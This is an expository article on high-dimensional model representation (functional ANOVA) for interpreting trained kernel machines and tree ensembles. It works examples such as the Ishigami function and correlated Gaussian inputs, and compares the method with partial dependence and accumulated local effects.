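# High-dimensional model representation: splitting kernel machines and tree ensembles into main effects and interactions

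## What the decomposition is

High-dimensional model representation (HDMR) writes a function of many inputs as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, one function for each input, one for each pair of inputs, one for each triple, and so on. Statisticians call the same expansion the functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. Researchers who study computer simulations often call it the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition and use it to find which inputs drive a simulation's output. Applied to a fitted machine-learning model, HDMR shows what the model does with each variable and which variables it combines.

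### Trained models as functions

A trained supervised model is a fixed function f that takes d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, such as a predicted price or the probability that a borrower defaults. Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* starts from this view. The only further requirement for HDMR is that the output has finite variance.

Kernel machines and tree ensembles are two common kinds of trained model, and both have short formulas. A kernel machine compares the new input with each training input and adds up the results:

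f(x) = Σᵢ ξᵢ K(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training input, the weights ξᵢ come from training, and the kernel K is a function that returns a number for any two inputs, often a larger number when they are more alike. Support vector machines and kernel ridge regression both make predictions of this form, up to an added constant. With the kernel (x·x′ + 1)², where x·x′ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, f is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs.

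A decision tree divides the input space into boxes R₁, R₂, … and predicts a constant cⱼ on each box. A tree ensemble is a weighted sum of such trees:

g(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ · 1(x lies in Rⱼ)  and  f(x) = Σₘ wₘ gₘ(x)

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight wₘ is typically the learning rate in a boosted ensemble, where each new tree corrects the ones before it, and 1/M in a random forest, which averages M trees (Bénard, 2025, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*).

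These formulas are exact but hard to read. In *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning*, Bastian and Rabitz (2018) fitted boosted ensembles of 5,000 trees each to Californian house prices, using eight inputs. A list of every box and constant would describe such a model completely, but nobody could see from it how the predicted price changes with income.

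### The expansion

For a function of three inputs, HDMR has eight terms:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

The constant f₀ is the average output. The functions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the main effects, and the remaining four are interaction components. For d inputs the same expansion reads

f(x) = Σ f_u(x_u), summed over all subsets u of {1, …, d}

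where x_u stands for the inputs whose numbers are in u, and the empty set gives f₀. Each input is either in u or not, so there are 2^d components. Ten inputs give 1,024 of them: one constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on up to a single component of all ten variables. Twenty inputs give more than a million. Bastian and Rabitz observe that most components are zero or insignificant for many functions of practical interest, which is what makes the expansion usable at all.

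The equation alone does not determine the components. Adding 5x₁ to f₁ and subtracting it from f₁₂ leaves the sum unchanged but greatly changes the apparent effect of x₁. Molnar's chapter gives a more extreme case, in which someone picks all the lower components arbitrarily and sets the highest one to the remainder. To rule this out, the expansion needs a condition that assigns to each main effect everything its variable can account for alone, and to each pair only what its two main effects cannot express. Plain averaging meets that condition when the inputs are independent.

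### Components by successive averaging

The procedure is easiest to follow on a table. Owen's slides *Sobol’ indices* (2016) use potato yields for three fertilizers and four varieties:

| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer 1 | 109.0 | 110.9 | 94.2 | 125.9 |
| Fertilizer 2 | 104.9 | 113.4 | 110.1 | 138.0 |
| Fertilizer 3 | 151.8 | 160.9 | 111.9 | 145.0 |

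The mean of all twelve yields is 123. Fertilizer 3 averages 142.4, so its main effect is +19.4. Variety 3 averages 105.4, so its main effect is −17.6. If the two effects added, variety 3 grown with fertilizer 3 would yield 123 + 19.4 − 17.6 = 124.8. The actual yield is 111.9, and the difference of −12.9 is the interaction in that cell.

For a function, averages over the input distribution (the probability distribution of the inputs) take the place of averages over rows and columns. Suppose the inputs are independent, and write M_u(x_u) for the average of f when the inputs in u have the fixed values x_u and all the others vary. Then

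f₀ = the average of f over all inputs

f₁(x₁) = M₁(x₁) − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = M₁₂(x₁, x₂) − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

and each higher component is the average given its own variables minus every component below it. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, obtains the components this way for inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and Bastian and Rabitz give the same recursion for any independent inputs.

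Substituting the main effects into the last line removes the recursion. Since f₁ = M₁ − f₀ and f₂ = M₂ − f₀, the pair component is

f₁₂ = M₁₂ − M₁ − M₂ + f₀

In the same way, a function of three inputs has the top component f₁₂₃ = f − M₁₂ − M₁₃ − M₂₃ + M₁ + M₂ + M₃ − f₀. The general pattern is the inclusion–exclusion formula, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, state as the standard theorem for independent inputs:

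f_u(x_u) = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |v|) M_v(x_v), summed over all subsets v of u

where |u| is the number of variables in u. The average given all of u enters with a plus sign, the averages given one variable fewer enter with a minus sign, and the signs go on alternating down to the overall mean.

The components depend on the input distribution as well as the function. For example, f = x₁x₂ has main effects when both inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, even though neither variable appears alone in the expression. The output rises with x₁ at every positive value of x₂, as Molnar's chapter points out for a product of positive inputs. Averaging gives f₀ = 1/4, f₁ = (x₁ − 1/2)/2, f₂ = (x₂ − 1/2)/2 and f₁₂ = (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2). The two main effects have variance 3/144 each and the interaction has 1/144, so the main effects account for six sevenths of the variance. If both inputs were instead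 uniform between −1 and 1, the averages M₁ and M₂ would be zero everywhere and the whole product would be interaction.

### Why the variances add up

The component variances in the product example sum to 7/144, the variance of x₁x₂. For every function of independent inputs, the component variances sum to the function's variance, because a component averages to zero over any one of its own variables.

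To see this for two variables, average f₁₂ = M₁₂ − M₁ − M₂ + f₀ over x₂ with x₁ fixed. M₁₂ becomes M₁, M₁ does not change because it does not contain x₂, and M₂ becomes f₀, so the result is M₁ − M₁ − f₀ + f₀ = 0. For a larger component f_u and any variable x_i in it, the subsets in the inclusion–exclusion formula form pairs that differ only in whether they contain i. Averaging over x_i makes the two terms of each pair equal, and their signs are opposite, so they cancel. Sobol′ takes this zero-average property as the definition of the decomposition and derives the averaging formulas from it.

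Any two different components, f_u and f_v, are uncorrelated. Some variable x_i belongs to only one of the sets u and v, say u. Averaging the product f_u f_v over x_i gives zero, because f_v does not depend on x_i and f_u averages to zero over it. The overall average of the product is therefore zero, and it equals the covariance because all components except the constant have mean zero.

Squaring f − f₀ and averaging then leaves only the squares of the components, because all the cross terms vanish:

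Var(f) = Σ Var(f_u), summed over all non-empty subsets u

Dividing each term by Var(f) gives shares that are never negative and sum to 1. Sobol′ calls them global sensitivity indices, and most of the literature now calls them Sobol indices.

This argument needs independence at the step where M₂ averages to f₀. If the inputs are dependent, fixing x₁ changes the distribution of x₂, so the average of M₂ is generally no longer f₀. The decomposition then uses a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality, under which each component is uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its own variables but may be correlated with components of other variables.

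### A worked example: the Ishigami function

Ishigami and Homma published a function of three inputs in 1990 that has become a recurrent test case for methods of this kind, according to OpenTURNS's *The Ishigami function*, a page in the documentation of an open-source library for uncertainty analysis:

f(x) = sin x₁ + a sin² x₂ + b x₃⁴ sin x₁

The usual constants are a = 7 and b = 0.1, and the inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. Three averages over that range are enough to derive the components: 0 for sin x₁, 1/2 for sin² x₂, and π⁴/5, or about 19.48, for x₃⁴.

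Averaging over everything leaves only the middle term, so f₀ = a/2 = 3.5.

With x₁ fixed, the average is sin x₁ + a/2 + b(π⁴/5) sin x₁. Subtracting f₀ gives f₁ = (1 + bπ⁴/5) sin x₁, or about 2.948 sin x₁.

With x₂ fixed, both terms that contain sin x₁ average to zero, which leaves a sin² x₂. Subtracting f₀ gives f₂ = a sin² x₂ − a/2 = −3.5 cos 2x₂.

With x₃ fixed, the terms in sin x₁ again average to zero and the rest averages to a/2. This equals f₀, so f₃ = 0.

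With x₁ and x₃ fixed, the average is sin x₁ + a/2 + b x₃⁴ sin x₁. Subtracting f₀, f₁ and f₃ leaves f₁₃ = b(x₃⁴ − π⁴/5) sin x₁. The other interactions are zero because x₂ appears only in a term of its own.

The components must add up to f at every point. For example, at x₁ = π/2, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, f equals 1, and the components are 3.5, 2.948, −3.5 and −1.948, which sum to 1.

The variances follow from the fact that sin² and cos² average 1/2 over whole periods. For the interaction, the variance of x₃⁴ is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25 = 16π⁸/225, and the factor sin x₁ halves it. These results agree with the formulas that OpenTURNS lists:

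| Component | Variance | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, main effect of x₁ | (1 + bπ⁴/5)²/2 | 4.346 | 0.314 |
| f₂, main effect of x₂ | a²/8 | 6.125 | 0.442 |
| f₁₃, interaction of x₁ and x₃ | 8b²π⁸/225 | 3.374 | 0.244 |
| Total | | 13.845 | 1 |

The interaction row matters most for interpretation. The variable x₃ has no main effect, so a plot of the average output against x₃ is a flat line at 3.5. Yet x₃ controls the amplitude of the wave in x₁, which is 1 when x₃ = 0 and about 10.7 when x₃ = π. The rising and falling halves of the wave cancel in the average, so no plot of the average output against a single variable can show this effect. An analyst who dropped x₃ because of the flat line would leave 24 percent of the variance unexplained, even with the best possible function of x₁ and x₂.

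Sobol′ gives a practical example in which two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Both main effects may be small while the interaction is large, which indicates that compounds containing both elements are important.

### Where the decomposition and its names come from

This expansion has many names because several fields arrived at it for different purposes. Bastian and Rabitz trace it to Ronald Fisher's 1921 work on the analysis of variance, which split tables such as the potato yields. In *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, Hoeffding (1948) studied quantities that average a function over all ordered selections of a few observations from a sample, such as Gini's mean difference and some rank correlations. The inputs in that setting are the independent observations. Statisticians still call the expansion the Hoeffding decomposition, and sometimes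 call its one-variable terms Hájek projections.

Ilya Sobol′ came to the decomposition from numerical integration, in a 1969 book, and at first called it "decomposition into summands of different dimensions". In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proved the decomposition theorem for integrable functions and added a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) algorithm to estimate how sensitive a function is to any group of its variables. In 2001, he considered the sensitivity indices "more or less evident" and the algorithm the real advance, since it requires only values of f.

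The name HDMR comes from chemistry. In *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations*, Rabitz and Aliş (1999) argued that for most well-defined physical systems, only low-order "correlations" of the inputs have much impact on the output, meaning joint effects on the output rather than statistical correlation between the inputs. In tests on several systems, the few lowest-order terms were often enough for good accuracy. The argument does not automatically carry over to trained models, but Ferrere and colleagues similarly report that components of one and two variables often captured most of the output variance in the models and data sets they tried. Rabitz and Aliş also introduced cut-HDMR, a variant that needs less computation. Their ANOVA-HDMR is the version that averages, and Bastian and Rabitz call both it and its extension to dependent inputs simply HDMR.

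That extension came from statistics. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied how well sums of functions of at most k variables can approximate an unknown regression function. With n observations and components of smoothness p, the error of Stone's estimates shrinks at the rate n^(−p/(2p + k)), where the exponent does not depend on the total number of inputs. For p = 2, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data when k = 2 and about 128 times as much when k = 10, which is a good statistical reason to prefer low orders. According to Ferrere and colleagues, hierarchical orthogonality was already present in Stone's work, and Huang made it explicit in 1998. They credit Hooker with recasting the decomposition for dependent inputs in 2007 as a constrained least-squares problem, under the name generalized functional ANOVA.

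Bastian and Rabitz combined these lines of work for machine learning in 2018, with constructions that compute HDMR for trained kernel machines and tree ensembles. Newer papers still use different names for the decomposition. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) calls it the Hoeffding functional decomposition and gives functional ANOVA and HDMR as equivalent terms.

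Computing the components is still much harder when the inputs are dependent. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls computing them in practice a difficult, open problem in general, with closed formulas only for independent inputs. Ferrere and colleagues have reduced the dependent case to estimating coefficients in an explicit family of functions when the inputs are continuous, lie in a bounded box and have a joint density that stays between two positive constants. They leave open how quickly the estimates converge as the sample grows.

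## Choosing the input distribution and the orthogonality rule

Most trained models have dependent inputs. Homes with more rooms usually have more bedrooms, and patients with high systolic blood pressure tend to have high diastolic pressure too. HDMR is still precisely defined for such inputs, but the averaging formula no longer gives the correct decomposition. The analyst must choose how to average over the other inputs and which condition separates an interaction from the main effects. These choices make no difference when the inputs are independent.

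### Why the averaging formula fails

The formula starts from M₁(x₁), the average of f with x₁ fixed and the other inputs varying. When the inputs are dependent, this average can be defined in two ways. The conditional average lets the other inputs vary as they do among cases with that value of x₁. The marginal average lets them vary over their whole distribution, regardless of x₁. The two averages agree when the inputs are independent, but for dependent inputs the formula gives wrong results with either one.

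The conditional average fails even on f = x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. In *Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function*, Iwasawa and Matsumori (2024) let x₁ = U and x₂ = U + V, where U and V are independent standard Gaussian variables. Given x₁, the average of x₂ is x₁, so the conditional average of f is 2x₁. This main effect wrongly includes the effect of x₂. Given x₂, the average of x₁ is x₂/2, so the second main effect is 1.5x₂. Subtracting both main effects from f leaves an interaction term of x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁ − 1.5x₂ = −x₁ − x₂/2, when it should be zero.

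The marginal average gets this sum right but fails on products. Take f = x₁x₂x₃, with x₁ and x₂ as before and an independent x₃ of mean 0 and variance 1. The product x₁x₂ averages 1, so M₃ = x₃. With x₁ and x₃ both fixed, x₂ averages 0, so M₁₃ = 0, and M₁ and f₀ are 0 too. The formula gives

f₁₃ = M₁₃ − M₁ − M₃ + f₀ = −x₃

This "interaction of x₁ and x₃" does not contain x₁. Iwasawa and Matsumori point out that Friedman's H-statistic, a common measure of interaction strength, uses the same subtraction.

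### Hierarchical orthogonality as a least-squares problem

Hooker's solution of 2007 was to drop the formula, keep the condition that an interaction contains nothing of lower order, and solve for all the components together. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, state the problem for a general input distribution. Among all collections of functions g_u, find the one that minimizes

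E[(f(x) − Σ g_u(x_u))²]

subject to

E[g_u(x_u) | x_v] = 0, where v is u with any one variable removed

for every non-empty set u. Here E stands for the average over the input distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". A main effect must have mean zero. A pair component f₁₂ must average to zero at every value of x₁, and also at every value of x₂. The averages are conditional, so they follow the dependence between the inputs.

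The collection includes a function of all d variables, so the squared error can always reach zero, and the constraints alone determine the expansion.

These constraints are equivalent to hierarchical orthogonality. Suppose f₁₂ averages to zero at each value of x₁, and let h(x₁) be any function of x₁. When x₁ is fixed, h(x₁) is constant, so the product h(x₁)f₁₂ also averages to zero, and f₁₂ is uncorrelated with h. Conversely, suppose f₁₂ is uncorrelated with every function of x₁, and let h(x₁) be the conditional average of f₁₂ given x₁. Then the average of h² is zero, so h is zero.

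The rule applies only to pairs of components whose sets of variables are nested. As Bastian and Rabitz note, it allows f₁ and f₂ to be correlated, and also f₁₂ and f₃. For example, the main effects of x₁ + x₂ are x₁ and x₂ minus their means, so they are as correlated as the inputs. For f₁₂ and f₃, consider f = x₁x₂ + x₃² with standard Gaussian inputs, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and x₃ has correlation 1/2 with each of them. The components f₁₂ = x₁x₂ and f₃ = x₃² − 1 satisfy every constraint, but their covariance is 1/2 because x₁ and x₂ probably have the same sign when x₃ is far from zero, so their product tends to be positive. With covariances like this one, the component variances alone no longer sum to the variance of f.

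### A worked example with correlated Gaussian inputs

Bastian and Rabitz give the components of any function β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ of two Gaussian inputs. With every coefficient equal to 1, the function is

f = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

Let the two inputs be jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. Then, given x₁, the average of x₂ is ρx₁ and the average of x₂² is ρ²x₁² + 1 − ρ².

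The product x₁x₂ averages ρ, so f₀ = 1 + ρ.

For the main effects, average the whole expansion over x₂ with x₁ fixed. The interaction drops out because of its constraint, which leaves

E[f | x₁] = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(x₂) | x₁]

The left side is 1 + x₁ + ρx₁ + ρx₁². Subtracting f₀ from both sides gives

(1 + ρ)x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1) = f₁(x₁) + E[f₂(x₂) | x₁]

Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves f unchanged, so f₁ and f₂ have the same form. The left side has a linear part and a quadratic part, which suggests trying f₁(x₁) = ax₁ + c(x₁² − 1), and the same for f₂. The average of f₂ given x₁ is then aρx₁ + cρ²(x₁² − 1), and the right side becomes

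a(1 + ρ)x₁ + c(1 + ρ²)(x₁² − 1)

The two sides match when a = 1 and c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The main effect of x₁ is therefore

f₁(x₁) = x₁ + ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₁² − 1)

with the same expression in x₂ for f₂. The interaction is whatever remains of f:

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ − ρ − ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₁² + x₂² − 2)

We can check the constraint by averaging f₁₂ over x₂ with x₁ fixed. The first two terms average to ρx₁² − ρ. The bracket x₁² + x₂² − 2 averages to x₁² + ρ²x₁² + 1 − ρ² − 2, which equals (1 + ρ²)(x₁² − 1). Multiplying this by ρ/(1 + ρ²) gives ρx₁² − ρ, and subtracting that from the first two terms leaves zero. By symmetry, f₁₂ also averages to zero over x₁ with x₂ fixed.

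At ρ = 1/2 the multiplier is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so f₁ = x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1) and f₁₂ = x₁x₂ + 0.3 − 0.4(x₁² + x₂²). At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, f equals 6, and the components f₀, f₁, f₂ and f₁₂ are 1.5, 3.2, 1 and 0.3. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, f equals −3, and the components are 1.5, 3.2, −0.8 and −6.9. The interaction is small at the first point, where the inputs have the same sign, as they usually do, and large at the second, where they take opposite extremes, as they rarely do.

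The formula for f contains no x₁², so the quadratic term in f₁ comes from the correlation between the inputs. When ρ is positive, x₂ tends to be high where x₁ is high and low where x₁ is low, so the product x₁x₂ tends to be positive at both ends of the range of x₁, much as a square is. Functions of x₁ alone and of x₂ alone can each reproduce part of this pattern. Hierarchical orthogonality assigns what they can reproduce to the main effects, and f₁₂ keeps only the part of the product that no sum of single-variable functions can express. With uncorrelated inputs, the same model has f₁ = x₁ and f₁₂ = x₁x₂.

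As ρ approaches 1, the multiplier approaches 1/2 and the interaction vanishes. This is expected, because when x₁ = x₂ = x the function reduces to 1 + 2x + x², which has only one variable.

### Partial dependence on the same function

Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced in 2001, is the most popular way to plot the effect of one input on a model's prediction. The usual version plots the marginal average M₁, and another plots the conditional average. In the Gaussian example, the marginal average is 1 + x₁ for any correlation ρ, or x₁ after centring. The centred conditional average is (1 + ρ)x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1).

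At ρ = 0, all three methods give x₁ as the main effect. At ρ = 1/2 and x₁ = 2, the HDMR main effect is 3.2, marginal partial dependence gives 2, and conditional partial dependence gives 4.5. The marginal version leaves the whole product in the interaction, including the part that x₁ can account for. The conditional version assigns the shared part of the product in full to both x₁ and x₂, and also adds to x₁'s main effect the part of x₂'s linear effect that x₁ predicts.

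Bastian and Rabitz compared the methods by adding up the shares of output variance that each method assigns to the two single-variable effects, including covariances. At ρ = 1 the function has only one variable, so the correct total is 1. HDMR gives 1, marginal partial dependence 4/3 and conditional partial dependence 4. Conditional partial dependence gives 4 because, when x₁ = x₂, each effect equals f minus its mean, so their sum is twice the centred function and has four times its variance. The caption of their table gives the input means as 1, but the table's formulas hold for means of 0. With means of 1, the linear part of f₁ would have slope 2.

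The 4/3 depends on how one centres the marginal average. Subtracting f₀ = 1 + ρ from 1 + x₁ leaves x₁ − ρ, which has mean −ρ rather than 0, and the table's formula matches the average square of this uncentred quantity. With true variances, the total at ρ = 1 is 2/3, so marginal partial dependence understates the single-variable share instead of overstating it. The correction also affects the rule of thumb that Bastian and Rabitz drew from the comparison, that marginal partial dependence is accurate for correlations below roughly 0.3. At ρ = 0.3, the uncentred formula gives 0.80, close to the 0.79 for HDMR, but the centred version gives 0.70. Whether that gap is tolerable depends on the use, and the threshold comes from a single function.

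The problem is clearer under strong negative correlation. At ρ = −1, the example becomes f = 1 − x₁², a parabola. The marginal effects, x₁ and x₂ = −x₁, cancel, so an analyst who added their plots would conclude that the prediction never changes.

Bastian and Rabitz also fitted boosted ensembles of 500 trees, each with depth at most four, to 1,000 random points from this function and used them to estimate marginal partial dependence. At ρ = 0 the summed share was 0.65, close to the exact 2/3. At ρ = 1 it was 1.14, which matches neither 4/3 nor 2/3. They suspect a bias in the tree algorithm. Another likely cause is that at ρ = 1 every training point lies on the line x₁ = x₂, but the marginal average also uses predictions away from that line, where no data constrain the ensemble.

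### Anchored decomposition and accumulated local effects

Two other rules also split a function into main effects and interactions, and neither uses hierarchical orthogonality. The anchored decomposition, which chemists know as cut-HDMR, replaces averages with a single reference point c, the anchor. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, write its lowest terms, for two inputs, as

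f₀ = f(c₁, c₂)

f₁(x₁) = f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, c₂)

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, x₂) + f(c₁, c₂)

This is the inclusion–exclusion formula with function values in place of averages. It doesn't require independent inputs or a probability distribution, and each component is zero wherever one of its variables equals its anchor value. But the components depend heavily on the anchor. In the Gaussian example, an anchor at (0, 0) gives f₁ = x₁, while an anchor at (1, 1) gives f₁ = 2(x₁ − 1), which is twice as steep.

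The method also needs predictions at points that take some feature values from a real case and the rest from the anchor, and some of these combinations cannot exist. Mase and colleagues list a patient whose systolic pressure is below the diastolic, a person who graduated before being born, and a house whose latitude and longitude place it in a lake. The training data contain few or no such cases, so they do little to constrain the model's predictions there.

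Accumulated local effects avoid these mixtures by working with slopes. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed the method, and a version by Apley and Zhu followed in 2020. The main effect of x₁ is

f₁(x₁) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x₁ | x₁ = z] dz − constant

where z runs from the bottom of the range of x₁ up to the value of interest, and the constant gives the effect mean zero. In words, take the slope of f in the x₁ direction, average it over the cases that have x₁ = z, and add up these average slopes from left to right.

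Trees have no useful slopes, so in practice the method uses differences. The analyst cuts the range of x₁ into short intervals. For each data point in an interval, the model makes two predictions, one with x₁ moved to the upper end of the interval and one with it moved to the lower end. The other inputs keep their observed values, so every prediction is for a point close to a real case. The average difference between the two predictions is the local effect for that interval, and the plot shows the running total of these averages.

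In the Gaussian example, the slope of f in x₁ is 1 + x₂. Its average given x₁ = z is 1 + ρz, and integrating this over z and centring gives f₁ = x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1). (Apley prints a main effect of ρ(x₁² − 1) for the product x₁x₂ alone, but the definition gives half of that.) Accumulated local effects therefore produce a quadratic term as well, with multiplier ρ/2 instead of HDMR's ρ/(1 + ρ²). At ρ = 1/2 the multipliers are 0.25 and 0.4, and at ρ = 1 both are 1/2.

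The matching interaction is x₁x₂ − (ρ/2)(x₁² + x₂²). At ρ = 1/2 its average given x₁ is about 0.19(x₁² − 1), so a function of x₁ alone could still account for some of it. By the method's own criterion, however, the interaction contains no main effect of x₁, because its average slope in x₁ is zero at every value of x₁.

The next table gives the effect of x₁ in the Gaussian example under each rule, and how much that effect increases from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 2 when ρ = 1/2. The last column gives the question each rule suits.

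| Rule | Effect of x₁ | Increase from 0 to 2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDMR | x₁ + ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x₁² − 1) | 3.6 | How much of the model's behaviour in this population can single variables express, and what is left for combinations? |
| Marginal partial dependence | x₁ | 2 | What would the average prediction be if every case had this value of x₁ and kept its other inputs? |
| Conditional partial dependence | (1 + ρ)x₁ + ρ(x₁² − 1) | 5 | What prediction should one expect for a case when only x₁ is known? |
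| Anchored at (0, 0) | x₁ | 2 | How does the prediction for one reference case change when x₁ changes? |
| Anchored at (1, 1) | 2(x₁ − 1) | 4 | The same, for a different reference case |
| Accumulated local effects | x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁² − 1) | 3 | How does the prediction respond to small changes in x₁ among cases that have about that value? |

The model f = x₂ ignores x₁, but conditional partial dependence gives x₁ an effect of ρx₁, while the other rules give it none. Reporting a nonzero effect is a fault if the aim is to describe the model's formula, but an auditor may want it. Mase and colleagues consider a lending model that never uses a protected attribute but may draw on inputs correlated with it. Methods that change the attribute's value detect no effect, but methods that condition on it, including the Shapley measure Mase and colleagues propose, can detect when the model infers the attribute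 indirectly.

An analyst can also keep the HDMR rule and change the input distribution. If the analyst keeps each input's observed distribution but treats the inputs as independent, the simple averaging formula applies again, and the example splits into 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. Apley cites Roosen's 1995 thesis for the view that this may be preferable, because it separates the direct effect of an input from the effects of other inputs correlated with it. The drawback, as with marginal partial dependence, is that the averages give full weight to combinations of inputs that may never occur.

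### Is orthogonality the right aim for a plot?

Apley argues that when the purpose is to see the effects, avoiding extrapolation matters more than making components uncorrelated. Apley's example has 200 points scattered tightly around the line x₂ = x₁, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each input. Marginal partial dependence at x₁ = 0.3 averages predictions along the entire vertical line at 0.3, almost all of which is far from any data. A regression tree cannot be expected to extrapolate well there, though a parametric model of the correct form might.

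Apley acknowledges that this criticism largely does not apply to Hooker's decomposition, which weights each point by the joint density and so gives little or no weight to empty regions. The remaining objections are to its orthogonality rule and how it is computed.

Hierarchical orthogonality allows main effects to be correlated with each other. For f = x₁ + x₂ with correlated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each minus its mean, and a zero interaction satisfy all of Hooker's constraints, so they are the HDMR whenever the solution is unique. The objection to the rule that uses this function applies only to decompositions that require uncorrelated main effects, which cannot return x₁ and x₂ and so misdescribe a very simple function.

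Iwasawa and Matsumori repeat the objection. They set six requirements for any method that separates main effects from interactions, and exclude Hooker's method because, they say, it may fail on x₁ + x₂. But HDMR meets all six wherever the decomposition is unique. For example, one requirement is that decomposing a component again returns only that component. A component already satisfies its own constraints, so it is a valid decomposition of itself, and uniqueness rules out any other.

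The same reasoning shows that the decomposition does not create spurious interactions in larger models. If f is the sum of a function of the inputs in a set I and a function of the inputs in a set J, we can decompose each part using only its own variables and add the results. The sum satisfies all the constraints, so it is the HDMR of f, and it has no component that combines a variable found only in I with one found only in J. An input that f does not depend on appears in no component. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* proves the corresponding result for tree ensembles in which every tree is a sum of this form.

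The objection still holds in a weaker form. When a model contains an interaction and its inputs are correlated, an HDMR main effect depends on the input distribution as well as the model's formula, as the term 0.4(x₁² − 1) shows. Accumulated local effects also depend on the distribution, with a multiplier of 0.25 instead of 0.4. Apley doubts that main effects mean much in such cases and calls the choice between the candidates "largely academic", since nobody should interpret them without the interaction. HDMR main effects should likewise be interpreted together with the interaction.

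The two methods differ more in how their components can be used. Apley reports finding no inner product (a generalized notion of correlation) under which accumulated local effects are orthogonal. Each component has zero effect of every other kind, which is a form of orthogonality, but it does not decompose the output variance. This hardly matters for a plot of how predictions respond to age. But HDMR has a clear advantage for deciding whether main effects and pairwise interactions reproduce a model well enough to replace it, because its constraints come from the same squared error that measures how well they reproduce the model.

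When Apley wrote, accumulated local effects took less computation than partial dependence. With n data points, they need 2n predictions for a main effect and 4n for a pair, however fine the grid. Partial dependence on a grid of K values per variable needs Kn for a main effect and K²n for a pair. Apley timed both on a boosted ensemble of 6,000 trees that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year from census records of 30,162 people. A main effect took about 9 seconds with accumulated local effects and 9 minutes with partial dependence. An interaction took 15 seconds and 35 minutes respectively, although the partial dependence grids were coarser. The two sets of plots were nearly identical, which suggests that on some real data the choice of rule matters less than the Gaussian example implies. Hooker's method was more cumbersome than either because it required estimating the joint density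 and solving for all the components simultaneously. Newer algorithms for tree ensembles work directly from a data sample, without a density estimate.

### When the decomposition exists and is unique

The reply to Apley relies on uniqueness, which requires that the inputs are not too strongly dependent. Stone and Hooker assumed the simplest condition, that the inputs lie in a bounded box and their joint density stays between two positive constants, so every combination of values in the box is possible. This excludes Gaussian inputs, whose density falls towards zero, and data in which some combinations are impossible, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic.

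Chastaing and colleagues proved existence and uniqueness under a weaker condition. Split the inputs into any two groups, u and the rest. There must be a constant M, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that

p(x) ≥ M · p_u(x_u) · p_rest(x_rest)

for every split and practically every x, where p is the joint density and the other two are the densities of the groups. In other words, no combination may be less likely than a fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. A density between two positive constants satisfies this automatically, but the new condition also allows inputs with unlimited range.

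Uniqueness follows from an inequality. For any functions h_u that satisfy the constraints, Chastaing and colleagues show that

E[(Σ h_u)²] ≥ δ^(m−1) · Σ E[h_u²], with δ = 1 − √(1 − M)

where m is the number of components. If f had two decompositions, the differences between matching components would sum to zero. The left side would then be zero, which forces each difference on the right to be zero too. The inequality also indicates how fragile the components can become. For M = 0.5 and two inputs there are four components, and the factor is about 0.025. In the worst case, then, large changes in individual components could almost cancel in their sum, and a small error in f could produce a much larger error in the components.

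Correlated Gaussian inputs fail even this condition. At ρ = 1/2, the joint density at the point (3, −3) is about 0.00014 times the product of the separate densities, and the ratio falls towards zero further out along the same line, so no fixed M satisfies the condition. The worked example therefore needs a different justification.

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) gives a decomposition for dependent inputs under two conditions. The first excludes perfect functional dependence. Any quantity that can be computed from either of two groups of inputs must depend only on the inputs they share, so no input can be an exact function of the others. The second limits statistical dependence through a matrix with one row and one column for each group of inputs. Its diagonal entries are 1, and every other entry is minus the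 largest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing everything their shared inputs can express. This matrix must be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive.

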